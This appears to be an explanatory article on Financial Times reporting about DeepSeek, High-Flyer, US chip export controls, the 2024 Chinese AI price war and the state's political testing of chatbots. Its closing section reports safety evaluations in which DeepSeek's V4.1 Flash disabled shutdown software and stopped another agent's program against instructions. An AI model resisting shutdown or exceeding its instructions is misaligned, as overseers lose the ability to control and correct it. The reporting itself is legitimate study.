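# Ryan McMorrow's Financial Times reporting on DeepSeek and Chinese AI

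## Who Ryan McMorrow is and what he has reported

Ryan McMorrow reports from Beijing for the Financial Times on Chinese technology companies, from early-stage start-ups to the country's largest groups. He has used the title "China corporate tech reporter". His reporting on artificial intelligence has covered DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model startled Silicon Valley in January 2025, and the Chinese state's political testing of chatbots. Financial Times reporters cover these subjects as a team, and several of the paper's best-known DeepSeek stories came from his colleagues Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu.

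Before joining the Financial Times, McMorrow worked in Beijing for The New York Times and the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). Before that, he did field research on migrant workers as a fellow of Fulbright, the US government's exchange programme. He holds a 2011 degree in East Asian Studies and Political Science from the University of California, Los Angeles, and spent two years in northern China learning Mandarin before the fellowship. According to his contributor page at the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, he worked and lived in a Chinese foam factory, harvested wheat and planted rice in Henan province, moved between construction sites, peddled fruit and went down coal mines in Hunan. Most of the stories listed there are about the trade war of Donald Trump's first term. One is about an Apple supplier that a labour group accused of forcing students to work "like robots".

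### Models, chips and export controls

A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often parts of words. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the errors. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference. The model produces its answer one token at a time, and developers usually charge by the token. DeepSeek's models are "open-weight" because the company publishes their trained parameters for anyone to download and run.

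Both jobs need AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia sells the leading ones, which grew out of graphics processors (GPUs) for video games. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips must exchange data constantly for weeks, and a fault in one can halt the whole run. Inference can run on far fewer chips, so a chip that handles it well may be a poor choice for training.

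Since 2022, the US government has used export controls to keep the best of these chips, and the tools for making them, out of China. The main steps are listed below.

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, among them Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of chipmaking equipment. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later created DeepSeek, had a head start: its co-founder Liang Wenfeng had begun buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, as Fortune (2025) noted, citing the Financial Times.
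- October 2023: the department extended the limits to the A800 and H800, slower versions that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Nvidia's next answer was the H20. A year later this was still the most powerful AI chip it could sell in China, according to Meyer (2024), in *Nvidia shares fall and its Chinese rivals soar*.
- April 2025: the Trump administration told Nvidia that it could not sell the H20 to China either. The research firm behind Trivium China's *Jensen Huang visits Beijing* (2025) gave the reported cost to Nvidia as $5.5bn.
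- July and August 2025: Trump reversed the decision, and Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing hesitated, and ordered regulators to look for "loopholes and back doors" in the chips, wrote Chris Miller, in *Trump wants China "addicted" to Nvidia chips. Beijing has other ideas*.
- December 2025: Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, a considerably stronger chip.
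- May 2026: China stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Nvidia had built to comply with the US rules. Chinese AI developers had been buying it because they could not get the H200, according to The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*.

Until 2025, the binding limits on Nvidia's sales in China were mostly American. After that, if a news story reported that a Chinese company was short of Nvidia chips, the cause might be that Washington had forbidden the sale or that Beijing had discouraged the purchase.

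### The record of bylines

Ryan McMorrow has written or co-written at least two Financial Times articles about AI. In June 2024 he wrote about High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that uses computer models to choose its trades, and its move into AI. *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (McMorrow and Hu, 2024), published the following month, covers the government's review of language models before release.

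McMorrow did not write three later DeepSeek stories that readers often link with him. Olcott and Wu (2025) described the company's sudden fame in *How small Chinese AI start-up DeepSeek shocked Silicon Valley*. Olcott alone wrote the profile of Liang a week later. In August 2025, Olcott and Wu reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train its next model on Huawei chips.

| Date | Subject | Byline |
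|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2024 | High-Flyer's move from trading into AI | McMorrow |
| 17 July 2024 | Political testing of chatbots | McMorrow and Hu |
| 24 January 2025 | DeepSeek's effect on Silicon Valley | Olcott and Wu |
| 31 January 2025 | Profile of Liang Wenfeng | Olcott |
| 14 August 2025 | DeepSeek's failed training on Huawei chips | Olcott and Wu |

The confusion is understandable because McMorrow had written about DeepSeek seven months before most Western readers heard of it, and Olcott covers the same industry for the same paper from the same city. The World Economic Forum's *Eleanor Olcott* page lists her as China technology correspondent in Beijing. Wu is the Hong Kong bureau chief and an Asia technology correspondent. She spent a decade investing in Chinese start-ups before returning to journalism, according to The Marketing Society's *Zijing Wu* profile, and that background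 is relevant when her stories rely on sources in the start-up world.

McMorrow does not appear to have stated his own view on AI risk or AI governance in any interview, podcast or post. The closest he comes is an occasional judgement in a news story, as when he and Hu called China's AI rules the toughest in the world.

### Reporting from records and hardware

McMorrow's most easily checked work predates his AI coverage. In May 2019, while Trump was moving to block Huawei's dealings with American companies, McMorrow published an AFP investigation of what the Chinese state had given the telecoms group. In *Huawei a key beneficiary of China subsidies that US wants ended*, McMorrow (2019), citing the company's annual reports, put the grants at 11bn yuan (about $1.6bn) over ten years, more than half of it unconditional. He also reported that the grants peaked at 0.8 per cent of sales in 2011 and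 then mattered less and less as revenue grew, which weakens the case against Huawei.

His land figures are harder to interpret. The city of Dongguan sold Huawei 127 hectares for a campus at about a tenth of the price of nearby residential land, but it had zoned the site for research, which may explain some of the gap. The housing land is better evidence of a favour. Between 2015 and 2018 a Huawei subsidiary was the only bidder in a series of auctions and bought 46 hectares at about a sixth of the going rate. McMorrow put the possible saving at up to 16.5bn yuan, which is more than ten years of grants put together.

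He then reported on the loans available to customers buying Huawei equipment. The state-owned China Development Bank opened a $10bn credit line for them in 2004 and tripled it in 2009. One borrower was the Brazilian operator Telemar, whose parent company, Oi, took a further $1.2bn deal in late 2015 and filed for bankruptcy six months later, owing the bank $650m. McMorrow identified the people he quoted by name and position, including the bank's president and a former US trade official. He also included Huawei's reply that companies in other countries receive subsidies too, and that it was "unfair" to call subsidies a key factor in its success.

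Anyone with the annual reports can redo the sum. The Wall Street Journal in effect did so that December, when it also counted $1.6bn in grants since 2008, in a passage that the engineers' society IEEE ComSoc reproduced on its technology blog. Because both newsrooms used the same reports, their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not that Huawei disclosed everything.

The Wall Street Journal's *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei’s Global Rise* (2019) gave a far bigger figure, putting the support available to the company at as much as $75bn, including grants, credit facilities and tax breaks. State lenders accounted for about $46bn of that, and more than $30bn of the lending was credit lines for Huawei's customers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government ‘no different’*. Huawei objected that its financing followed market rules. Whether a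 credit line offered to a Brazilian phone company counts as aid to Huawei depends on how aid is defined, but readers can at least see the Journal's definition and dispute it.

In September 2024 the Financial Times reported that a teardown of a Huawei laptop, the Qingyun L540, showed it still relied on foreign parts. The finding mattered because, according to a summary of the paper's coverage by the website Huawei Central, government bodies and state groups used the laptop widely and it was part of Xinchuang, a Chinese campaign to replace foreign information technology.

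The Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart the same laptop for Bloomberg and found that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made its 5-nanometre processor in 2020, around the time US sanctions cut Huawei off. The finding, carried by The Japan Times (2024), undercut speculation that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made a major technical advance. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540-011 Deep Dive Teardown* compares two versions of the laptop. The earlier one had memory from Western Digital, an American company, and the later one had memory from SK Hynix of South Korea. Both also contained many Chinese chips.

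So the claim about foreign parts has independent support, though with limits. Suppliers change between versions, so a teardown describes one machine and not a whole product line. The maker of a memory chip is fairly easy to identify, but identifying the factory behind a Huawei-designed processor took laboratory work, and TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* page describes the result as a finding made "with high confidence".

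### Reporting from unnamed people

Readers cannot check much of the Financial Times's reporting on chip purchases and private meetings in China this way, because it relies on "people familiar with the matter", sources whom the reporter knows but does not name. The newspaper has good reasons to withhold their names. An employee of a Chinese technology company who talks to a foreign newspaper about regulators may lose a job, or worse, and many of these stories would not exist without a promise of anonymity. But the phrase can describe either an executive who attended a meeting or a banker who heard about it secondhand.

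Readers can still check how many sources the reporter claims, whether the company responded and whether later events fit the report, but they can't check who the sources are, what their motives are or whether they are independent of one another. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop testing and ordering a particular Nvidia chip. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US Chinas larger agendas*. That would be strong evidence if each of them had seen the order, but only as good as a single source if all three had heard about it from the same colleague.

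Other outlets sometimes confirm part of such a story. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Beijing in April 2025, anonymous sources told the Financial Times that he was to meet Vice Premier He Lifeng and DeepSeek's Liang. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the meeting with He. Nobody confirmed the one with Liang, and Nvidia declined to comment, Fortune reported. The sources evidently knew something about Huang's schedule, which makes the second meeting more believable. Their account of the conversation is harder to check, because only someone in the room, or briefed by someone who was, could vouch for it. Trivium China relayed it as a discussion of a new chip that would suit Chinese customers and still comply with US rules.

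For its May 2026 story on the blocked gaming card, the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people and a document that showed the card on a customs list of banned goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*. The document makes the story better supported than it would be by sources alone. A false report would also have been hard to sustain, because importers would soon learn whether their shipments cleared customs.

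McMorrow's own article on chatbot testing uses both methods. The claim that officials made companies submit to a review comes from "multiple people involved in the process", and the most vivid quotation comes from an unnamed employee of a Hangzhou AI company that failed the first time without a clear explanation. McMorrow and Hu also use material that anyone could look up or repeat: standards published that February, a named developer's account of how filters work, and chatbots' answers to the Financial Times's questions. The CAC and the companies did not immediately respond. The existence and content of the rules are therefore well supported, but the account of what being audited is like relies on a handful of people.

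That difference tends to get lost when the story is retold. The China scholar Victor Mair quoted the Hangzhou employee's story in *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log. He treated it as typical of the whole industry, with companies failing and passing without knowing why, and concluded that testing on such premises would ensure that China's AI efforts ended in "abject failure". DeepSeek, which is also based in Hangzhou, released R1 six months later.

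## How a hedge fund became an AI lab and set off a price war

McMorrow's June 2024 profile of High-Flyer ran under the headline "The Chinese quant fund-turned-AI pioneer". By 2021 all of the fund's trading strategies used AI, and observers compared it with Renaissance Technologies, the American pioneer of computer-driven investing. McMorrow reported that since 2018 its funds had consistently beaten the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. After the Chinese authorities cracked down on quant funds in February 2024, High-Flyer's funds trailed the index by four percentage points.

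The profile therefore described an AI lab whose only backer had just run into trouble. High-Flyer had further trouble in October 2024, when a sudden market rally led it to close the products it had designed to make money whichever way the market moved. But the fund recovered, and DeepSeek kept its funding. High-Flyer returned 56.6 per cent in 2025, second only to Lingjun Investment among China's large hedge-fund firms, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek founder’s High-Flyer ranks among China’s top hedge-fund firms* (2026).

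### From trading profits to chips

Liang Wenfeng and two classmates from Zhejiang University started the hedge fund High-Flyer in the mid-2010s, having worked on computer trading since their student days. Such funds use a model to estimate, from past prices and trading volumes, which shares will do slightly better than the rest, and then place many small bets. China suited the method because individual investors dominate its stock market and often trade on impulse. According to a Chinese data provider cited by Fortune (2025), at least five High-Flyer funds beat their benchmarks by an average of more than 20 per cent over five years.

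The money in a hedge fund belongs to its clients, so the manager can spend only its fees and the returns on its own capital. High-Flyer's assets passed 100bn yuan in 2021. An illustrative fee of 1 per cent a year on that sum would have brought in 1bn yuan, about what High-Flyer spent on its second computing cluster, before counting any share of the gains.

Liang described the purchases to the journalist Lily Yu in his first public interview, published in English translation as *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). High-Flyer had about 100 graphics cards in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. It then built Fire-Flyer 1, with 1,100 chips, for about 200m yuan, and in 2021 invested 1bn yuan in Fire-Flyer 2, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s. Liang said trading alone would have needed only "a few cards", and attributed the rest to curiosity about what AI could do. When Yu raised the theory that quant funds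 talk up AI to promote their other business, Liang replied that High-Flyer no longer raised much money from the public.

Whatever the motive, the timing was lucky. ChatGPT appeared a month after the US controls of October 2022, and every large Chinese technology company then wanted chips like the A100. When High-Flyer announced its new lab in April 2023, it already had the hardware and a team of engineers. No more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics chips at the time, according to a Chinese business magazine that Yu cited.

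DeepSeek relied on High-Flyer's research budget at least partly because its focus on research put other investors off. Liang said he had approached venture capital firms, but they wanted a product soon and a way to sell their stakes, and he was offering neither. A representative of another quant firm made a similar point to Caixin Global (2025), saying that Chinese investors, unlike OpenAI's American backers, favoured simple business models.

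Self-funding left Liang free to run an unusual company. DeepSeek built no consumer apps in its first year, released open-weight models and hired mostly recent graduates. It usually did not assign roles in advance. Liang spent his days reading papers, writing code and joining group discussions like any other researcher, according to Yu, who interviewed him again in July 2024. One result was the design change behind DeepSeek's low prices. A young researcher thought of it while studying how others had modified the same part of the model, and the company gave him a team, which spent months making it work.

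### Were there really 10,000 A100s?

DeepSeek's engineers described the cluster in a technical paper two months after McMorrow's profile. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was built in 2021 with 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers of eight chips each, along with nearly 200 storage servers. This matches what Liang told Yu but does not independently confirm it, because Liang is one of the paper's authors.

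The engineering detail makes the number more believable. Nvidia's standard server, the DGX-A100, joins its eight chips with fast direct links. High-Flyer bought the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot. Each of its servers reached about 83 per cent of the standard machine's speed in basic calculations, for 60 per cent of the price. The engineers also saved on the network, using 122 switches where they estimated a comparable DGX cluster would need 1,320. They put the overall cost at about half that of Nvidia's design.

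The chips in the cheaper servers had no direct links and exchanged data more slowly, so the engineers had to write their own communication software to compensate. They chose this design because most of the models they expected to train in 2021 were small. Once large language models arrived, they added direct links between pairs of chips. High-Flyer evidently did not foresee exactly what it would need, which fits Liang's story of curiosity better than one of a planned stockpile.

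High-Flyer's engineering blog described the cluster as having 5,000 A100s in 625 servers as of 2022, half the number given later. The company may have filled the cluster in stages, in which case "10,000 in 2021" would describe the project as a whole rather than the number of chips running that year.

A larger dispute is over which chips DeepSeek acquired afterwards. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, guessed in 2024 that it had access to more than 50,000 chips from Hopper, the Nvidia generation that followed the A100. The translators of Yu's 2024 interview relayed this as his "best guess". Hopper includes the H800 and H20, so even if Patel was right, that would not show that DeepSeek had broken the US rules.

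### The price war of May 2024

In early May 2024, DeepSeek released its V2 model and charged 1 yuan per million tokens of input (the text a customer sends), about one-seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. It charged 2 yuan per million tokens of output (the text the model writes), according to Zhao's *Igniting a price war in the Chinese large-scale model market!* (2024).

Zhipu AI, a Beijing start-up, lowered a price five days later, but only for an entry-level model. ByteDance went further on 15 May, offering its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan. On 21 May Alibaba cut the price of Qwen-Long, a model for long documents, from 20 yuan to 0.5. Baidu responded within about four hours by making two of its lighter models free, according to KrASIA's *LLM prices hit rock bottom in China*.

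Consider a company that uses a model to check 30,000 contracts a month, each 10,000 tokens long. It sends 300 million input tokens, and its bill for them depends on the model:

| Model | Yuan per million input tokens | Monthly bill in yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Long before 21 May 2024 | 20 | 6,000 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1 | 300 |
| Doubao from 15 May | 0.8 | 240 |
| Qwen-Long from 21 May | 0.5 | 150 |

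An Alibaba customer's bill would have dropped from about $830 to $21 overnight. The table excludes output because Alibaba's 97 per cent cut applied to the input price, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Slashes Main AI Model Price by 97% to World's Lowest* specified. The omission makes little difference for this customer, since a 500-token note on each contract would add only 30 yuan to the DeepSeek bill.

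DeepSeek could charge so little partly because V2 needed less memory for each user. A language model uses every earlier token to generate the next one. To avoid repeating calculations, the server stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. This store grows with the length of the text and the number of users, and it can fill a chip's memory before its computing power is fully used. DeepSeek's new design, multi-head latent attention, stores a compressed version and computes what it needs from that. Yu reported that this cut the memory to between 5 and 13 per cent of the usual amount. A store that would have filled one of High-Flyer's 40-gigabyte A100s would shrink to between 2 and 5 gigabytes, leaving room to serve many more users at once.

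V2 also reduced computation by using a "mixture of experts" design. Parts of the network consist of many small sub-networks, and for each token a routing step picks a few of them and skips the rest. The model has 236 billion parameters but uses about 21 billion for any one token. A large model can therefore run with close to the computation of a small one, although the server must still hold all of the parameters in memory.

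Liang told Yu that DeepSeek had set its price by adding a small margin to its costs, and that he had not expected anyone to react. He thought the larger companies had higher costs and were selling at a loss to win users. His explanation is plausible, given the design, but only DeepSeek could check it. It is unclear whether the costs included what High-Flyer originally spent on the chips, and that affects whether 1 yuan was a profitable price.

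DeepSeek did not start the price war alone, though Chinese media called it the catalyst. Liang said the other giants joined because ByteDance matched DeepSeek's price with its flagship model, and Yicai Global likewise presented Alibaba's cut as following ByteDance's. The big companies also had their own reasons to cut prices. BusinessLIVE (2024) described the cuts as part of a price war in cloud computing, where customers who come for cheap tokens may go on to rent storage and servers.

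Start-ups had no such sideline, and Le reported at the time, in *Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance heat up price war in China's AI market*, that the cuts put them under pressure. Liang predicted that only two or three of DeepSeek's six main start-up rivals would survive. At least three were still releasing competitive models in April 2026. Two of them, MiniMax and Zhipu (by then listed as Knowledge Atlas), had sold shares in Hong Kong that January, and their shares had since risen by 370 and 700 per cent respectively, according to Fortune (2026). The price war did not ruin the strongest start-ups, and investors evidently thought these companies could make money at the lower prices.

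### The $5.6m model

DeepSeek's best-known number concerns training, not use. In December 2024 it released V3, the model from which it developed R1, with a technical report that put the training cost at $5.576m. The company counted 2.788 million hours of work by H800 chips and assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

This comes to about 57 days of continuous work on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. Even at $3 an hour, the total would be only $8.4m, so the assumed rent is not the main weakness.

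The figure covers little of what it took to develop V3. DeepSeek wrote that it counted only V3's official training and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part contributes.) The figure also leaves out salaries, and it includes the cost of the chips only for the hours of the final run, as though DeepSeek had rented them.

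Critics objected, with good reason, to comparing this number with the entire budgets of American labs. Liang had made part of their argument himself in 2023. He told Yu that copying a published model takes a few training runs and costs little, but research needs "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", which require more computing power and better people. Fire-Flyer 2 alone cost about 27 times the V3 figure. If Patel's guess of 50,000 Hopper chips was right, a year's use of them at $2 an hour would come to $876m, and V3's final run would have taken less than 1 per cent of that chip time.

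The $5.6m figure is not false, but it covers only what the final run would cost someone who already knew exactly what to do and could rent the chips. Engineers can use such figures to compare the efficiency of two training runs. It was misleading to treat the $5.6m as the price of building DeepSeek, which the company had not claimed.

### Outside money arrives

When Yu asked in July 2024 about raising funds, Liang said DeepSeek had no short-term plans to do so. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the ban on advanced chips.

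In April 2026 the Financial Times and the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was seeking money from Tencent and Alibaba at a valuation of $20bn. According to the Financial Times, as relayed by Fortune, DeepSeek was not short of cash but needed a deal to help with its researchers. Unlike DeepSeek, rivals with listed shares could offer staff a stake with a known price.

The first round, completed in June, raised about 51bn yuan ($7bn). Liang himself put in about 20bn and Tencent about 10bn, according to the Hangzhou news report *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026). In May, Liang repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, according to Jiang (2026) in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*.

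A second round followed within months. It raised about 105.5bn yuan ($15.8bn) from nearly 30 investors and valued the company at about 615.5bn yuan, up from around 330bn in June, according to press reports the Yicai journalist Liu Xiaojie gathered in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (2026). Tencent and the battery maker CATL each put in about 10bn yuan.

DeepSeek had not confirmed these amounts by 19 November, but company registry records support the ratio between them. The partnership that holds the new investors' money owns 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek, and 105.5bn is 17.1 per cent of 615.5bn. Both amounts could still be too high or too low by the same proportion.

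IT之家 calculates in *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) that Liang's stake fell from about 82 per cent in June to 67.42 per cent. His control fell much less because the new investors are limited partners, who share in any gains but have no votes in DeepSeek. The partnership's managing partner is a company that Liang owns almost entirely. Counting the partnership's shares and his own, he controls at least 84 per cent.

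So Liang can still put research ahead of profit if he chooses, but he now has investors who will want a return. DeepSeek has hired its first chief financial officer and, according to Chinese press reports, asked the broker CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. State-backed investors supplied 27 per cent of the second round, up from 2 per cent of the first, according to The Information, as relayed by 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). According to the same report, DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target midway because it wanted a cushion in case the AI boom turned out to be a bubble, and because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive.

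## How Chinese regulators test chatbots for political compliance

In July 2024 McMorrow and Hu reported from Beijing that Chinese officials were testing companies' language models to make sure they "embody core socialist values". China's AI rules use this phrase mainly as a heading for banned content, which covers calls to subvert the state, separatism and harm to the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography.

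Several Chinese ministries issued the legal basis for the tests, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in July 2023, a year before McMorrow and Hu's report. The measures require public AI services to uphold socialist values and train on data from "lawful sources", according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). Article 17 calls for a security assessment, and a technical standard published in February 2024 explains how to carry one out, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. McMorrow and Hu added a description of what officials did in practice.

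### The review as companies described it

The CAC made ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, 01.AI and others take part in the tests. Officials in its local offices around the country asked each model a long list of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. They also reviewed the training data and the company's other safety procedures.

A special CAC team carried out the audit in the conference room of the Hangzhou company that failed its first review. The company's staff then asked people at other AI companies for advice, guessed at what to change and adjusted the model. The model passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

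The CAC's own questions are not public. The closest equivalent in the article is a test by a laboratory at Fudan University in Shanghai. A reader copied some of its questions into the comments on Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. One was about how to criticise the economic policies of "a certain large Asian country", a phrasing that a filter for the word "China" would miss.

ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, scored highest in the Fudan test, with a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 7.1 per cent. Even Doubao's score is well below the 90 per cent pass mark in the official standard, so Fudan probably asked harder questions or marked the answers more strictly.

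### What the written rules require

The February 2024 standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, comes from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud division and Fudan helped draft the text. Before filing with the regulator, a company must write test questions and try them on its model, or hire someone else to do so. Three senior people must sign the report of an in-house assessment, although one person may sign in more than one capacity.

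The standard lists 31 risks, and the company must check the model's answers for all of them. It must also check that the model refuses the questions it is supposed to refuse.

| Test | Questions in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the answers | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
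| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

McMorrow and Hu wrote that models should not reject more than 5 per cent of questions. This simplifies the rule, which applies that limit only to questions the model should answer. A model may refuse at most 15 in a sample of 300 such questions, and must refuse at least 285 in a sample of 300 that it should not answer.

Without the 5 per cent limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused every question, since a refusal contains no banned content. McMorrow and Hu reported that officials did not want AI that dodged all political topics. The questions a model should answer cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", which a nervous developer might prefer to avoid. A refusal also leaves the user without the official version of events.

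Companies may behave differently after approval. A developer in Shanghai told the Financial Times that models have to respond during the tests, but "once they go live, no one is watching", and that some companies had blocked every question about Xi. The standard does not permit this, so if the developer was right, enforcement was weak. It requires a live service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to produce illegal content, and to answer all others.

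Under the standard, the company does the testing, and the text does not mention Xi, so the unnamed sources are the only evidence for the office visit and the questions about him. The two accounts are compatible because the CAC can run its own tests before accepting a filing.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

A national standard with the same title, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and 01.AI helped draft it. The pass marks stayed the same, but the test questions must now cover images, audio, video and every language a service supports. The refusal rates and the size of the keyword list moved to an appendix "for reference", while the 90 per cent rule for answers stayed in the main text.

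The American research centre that translated the standard doubted whether regulators could enforce its stricter parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how often they update their models.

In 2026 the authorities started building a safety benchmark for large models to add to this system, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. This common set of tests would address problems such as data leaks and invented answers.

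### One question through the filters

Developers control a chatbot's answers at four points. A question from the July 2024 article, "is President Xi Jinping a great leader?", can illustrate how each one works.

Under the 2024 standard, a company may not train a model on a source if more than 5 per cent of its material is illegal or "unhealthy". It must filter the rest with keywords, software and human checks. If an article attacking Xi never enters the training data, the model is less likely to reproduce its arguments.

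Some of this material still gets through. The rules allow automated checks to find problems in up to 2 per cent of the sampled data, and 2 per cent of a 10 trillion-token training set would be 200 billion tokens. Developers also need large amounts of English text, which is harder to filter to Beijing's standards. An employee of a Beijing start-up told the Financial Times that the company's underlying model was "very, very uninhibited".

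Software can check a user's question against a list of sensitive keywords before the model responds. The 2024 standard recommends at least 10,000 terms and weekly updates. Industry insiders cited Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, as an example of this method because it rejected most questions about Xi. Keyword matching is fast and needs little computing power, but it can't distinguish an admirer's question from a critic's.

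Under the 2024 standard, companies were to take measures such as suspending service for users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day. The 2025 version lets companies set the limit.

If the question passes the keyword check, the model's answer depends partly on further training by the developer. People write or approve answers to sensitive questions, and training on these makes similar answers more likely. The 2025 standard suggests collecting questions that produce risky answers, using them to improve the model, and retesting it. At least one reviewer must approve each safety example.

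Doubao's reply to the Financial Times may have resulted from such training. It listed Xi's accomplishments at length and added that he is "undoubtedly a great leader". The newspaper did not establish how ByteDance produced this answer.

A final piece of software checks the model's answer and can replace it. When the Financial Times asked 01.AI's Yi-large the question about Xi and another about human rights, the model gave a nuanced answer that included critics' views of Xi's record on free speech. An apology soon replaced the answer.

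Huan Li, who was building a chatbot called Chatie.IO, told the newspaper that a second model sorts the text into categories, much as an email program sorts spam. If the text falls into a sensitive category, the system replaces it. Elsewhere on the Chinese internet, human censors still make the final decision on ambiguous material flagged by AI tools, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A chatbot can't keep its user waiting for a human censor, so more of the software's mistakes are likely to go uncorrected.

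Just replacing the model's answers should not be enough to pass the official test. The standard defines "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. Read literally, this means at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable before the last filter is applied, so a company also has to change the model itself.

### How much censorship later tests found

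In September 2026, the German company Aleph Alpha published a test of Chinese models, including ones from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, on 967 sensitive topics. Between 17 and 41 per cent of the answers were balanced, depending on the model, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). In the other cases, the models repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused to answer.

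The American testing company Vals AI got more mixed results two weeks later. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), the company's researchers asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open-ended questions. They varied the language, what they told the model about the user and the kind of answer they requested, then scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most).

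Some Chinese models criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and cited documentation by the United Nations, journalists and others. Its answer was blunter than one that disappeared from 01.AI's chatbot in 2024.

The Vals score measures political lean, not accuracy. An answer counts as pro-China if it agrees with an official position, even when that position is true. Aleph Alpha's percentages likewise depend on what its researchers considered balanced.

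Results can also depend on how researchers access a model. Those who download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers get the effects of its training, including any political slant, but not the keyword list or replacement software, which run on the company's servers. A model may therefore criticise Beijing on a researcher's computer while the same company's public chatbot in China refuses to discuss the subject.

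### Did censorship hold back Chinese AI?

Victor Mair's prediction of "abject failure" was wrong. In the week after its release on 17 October 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a platform where developers can compare and use models from many companies, and was the most-used model there. The figures come from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety-testing group, reported in a Reuters story in AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

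Much of the work people want from AI has nothing to do with politics. The South China Morning Post opinion article *Risk of censorship to China's AI leadership ambitions is overblown* gave the example of a Huawei model for coal mines, which analyses camera signals to check the ropes attached to mine cars. The 2023 measures do not apply to it. A developer who wants a model to correct computer code also has little reason to care what it would write about Xi.

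The OpenRouter figures rule out outright failure, but they do not show that censorship had no drawbacks. Companies still spent months on reviews and paid engineers to build filters. Nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without that work, and DeepSeek's low prices attract customers regardless of the political rules. The drawbacks are probably greater for products that people use to learn about history or current affairs, and a ranking of developers' favourite models is a poor measure of them.

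### Political compliance and dangerous misuse

The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean "safety" or "security", and English translations of the AI rules usually choose "safety". A "safe" chatbot in this sense may only be avoiding banned political content. That doesn't show that it would refuse to help someone make a weapon, or that an AI agent built on it would stay under its user's control.

Under one sentence in the 2024 standard, companies were to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The standard had no test or pass mark for these dangers, and they are not named in its list of 31 risks, although the list does include promoting terrorism and violence. The 2025 standard has the same 31 risks, but its main text does not include the sentence about malware and weapons.

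In October 2026, Fangcun ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public interface, without funding from the company, to see whether an agent using the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of tests when researchers warned it that a shutdown was coming, and in 2 per cent when they explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another task, it stopped a different agent's program to free up memory, despite an instruction not to interfere.

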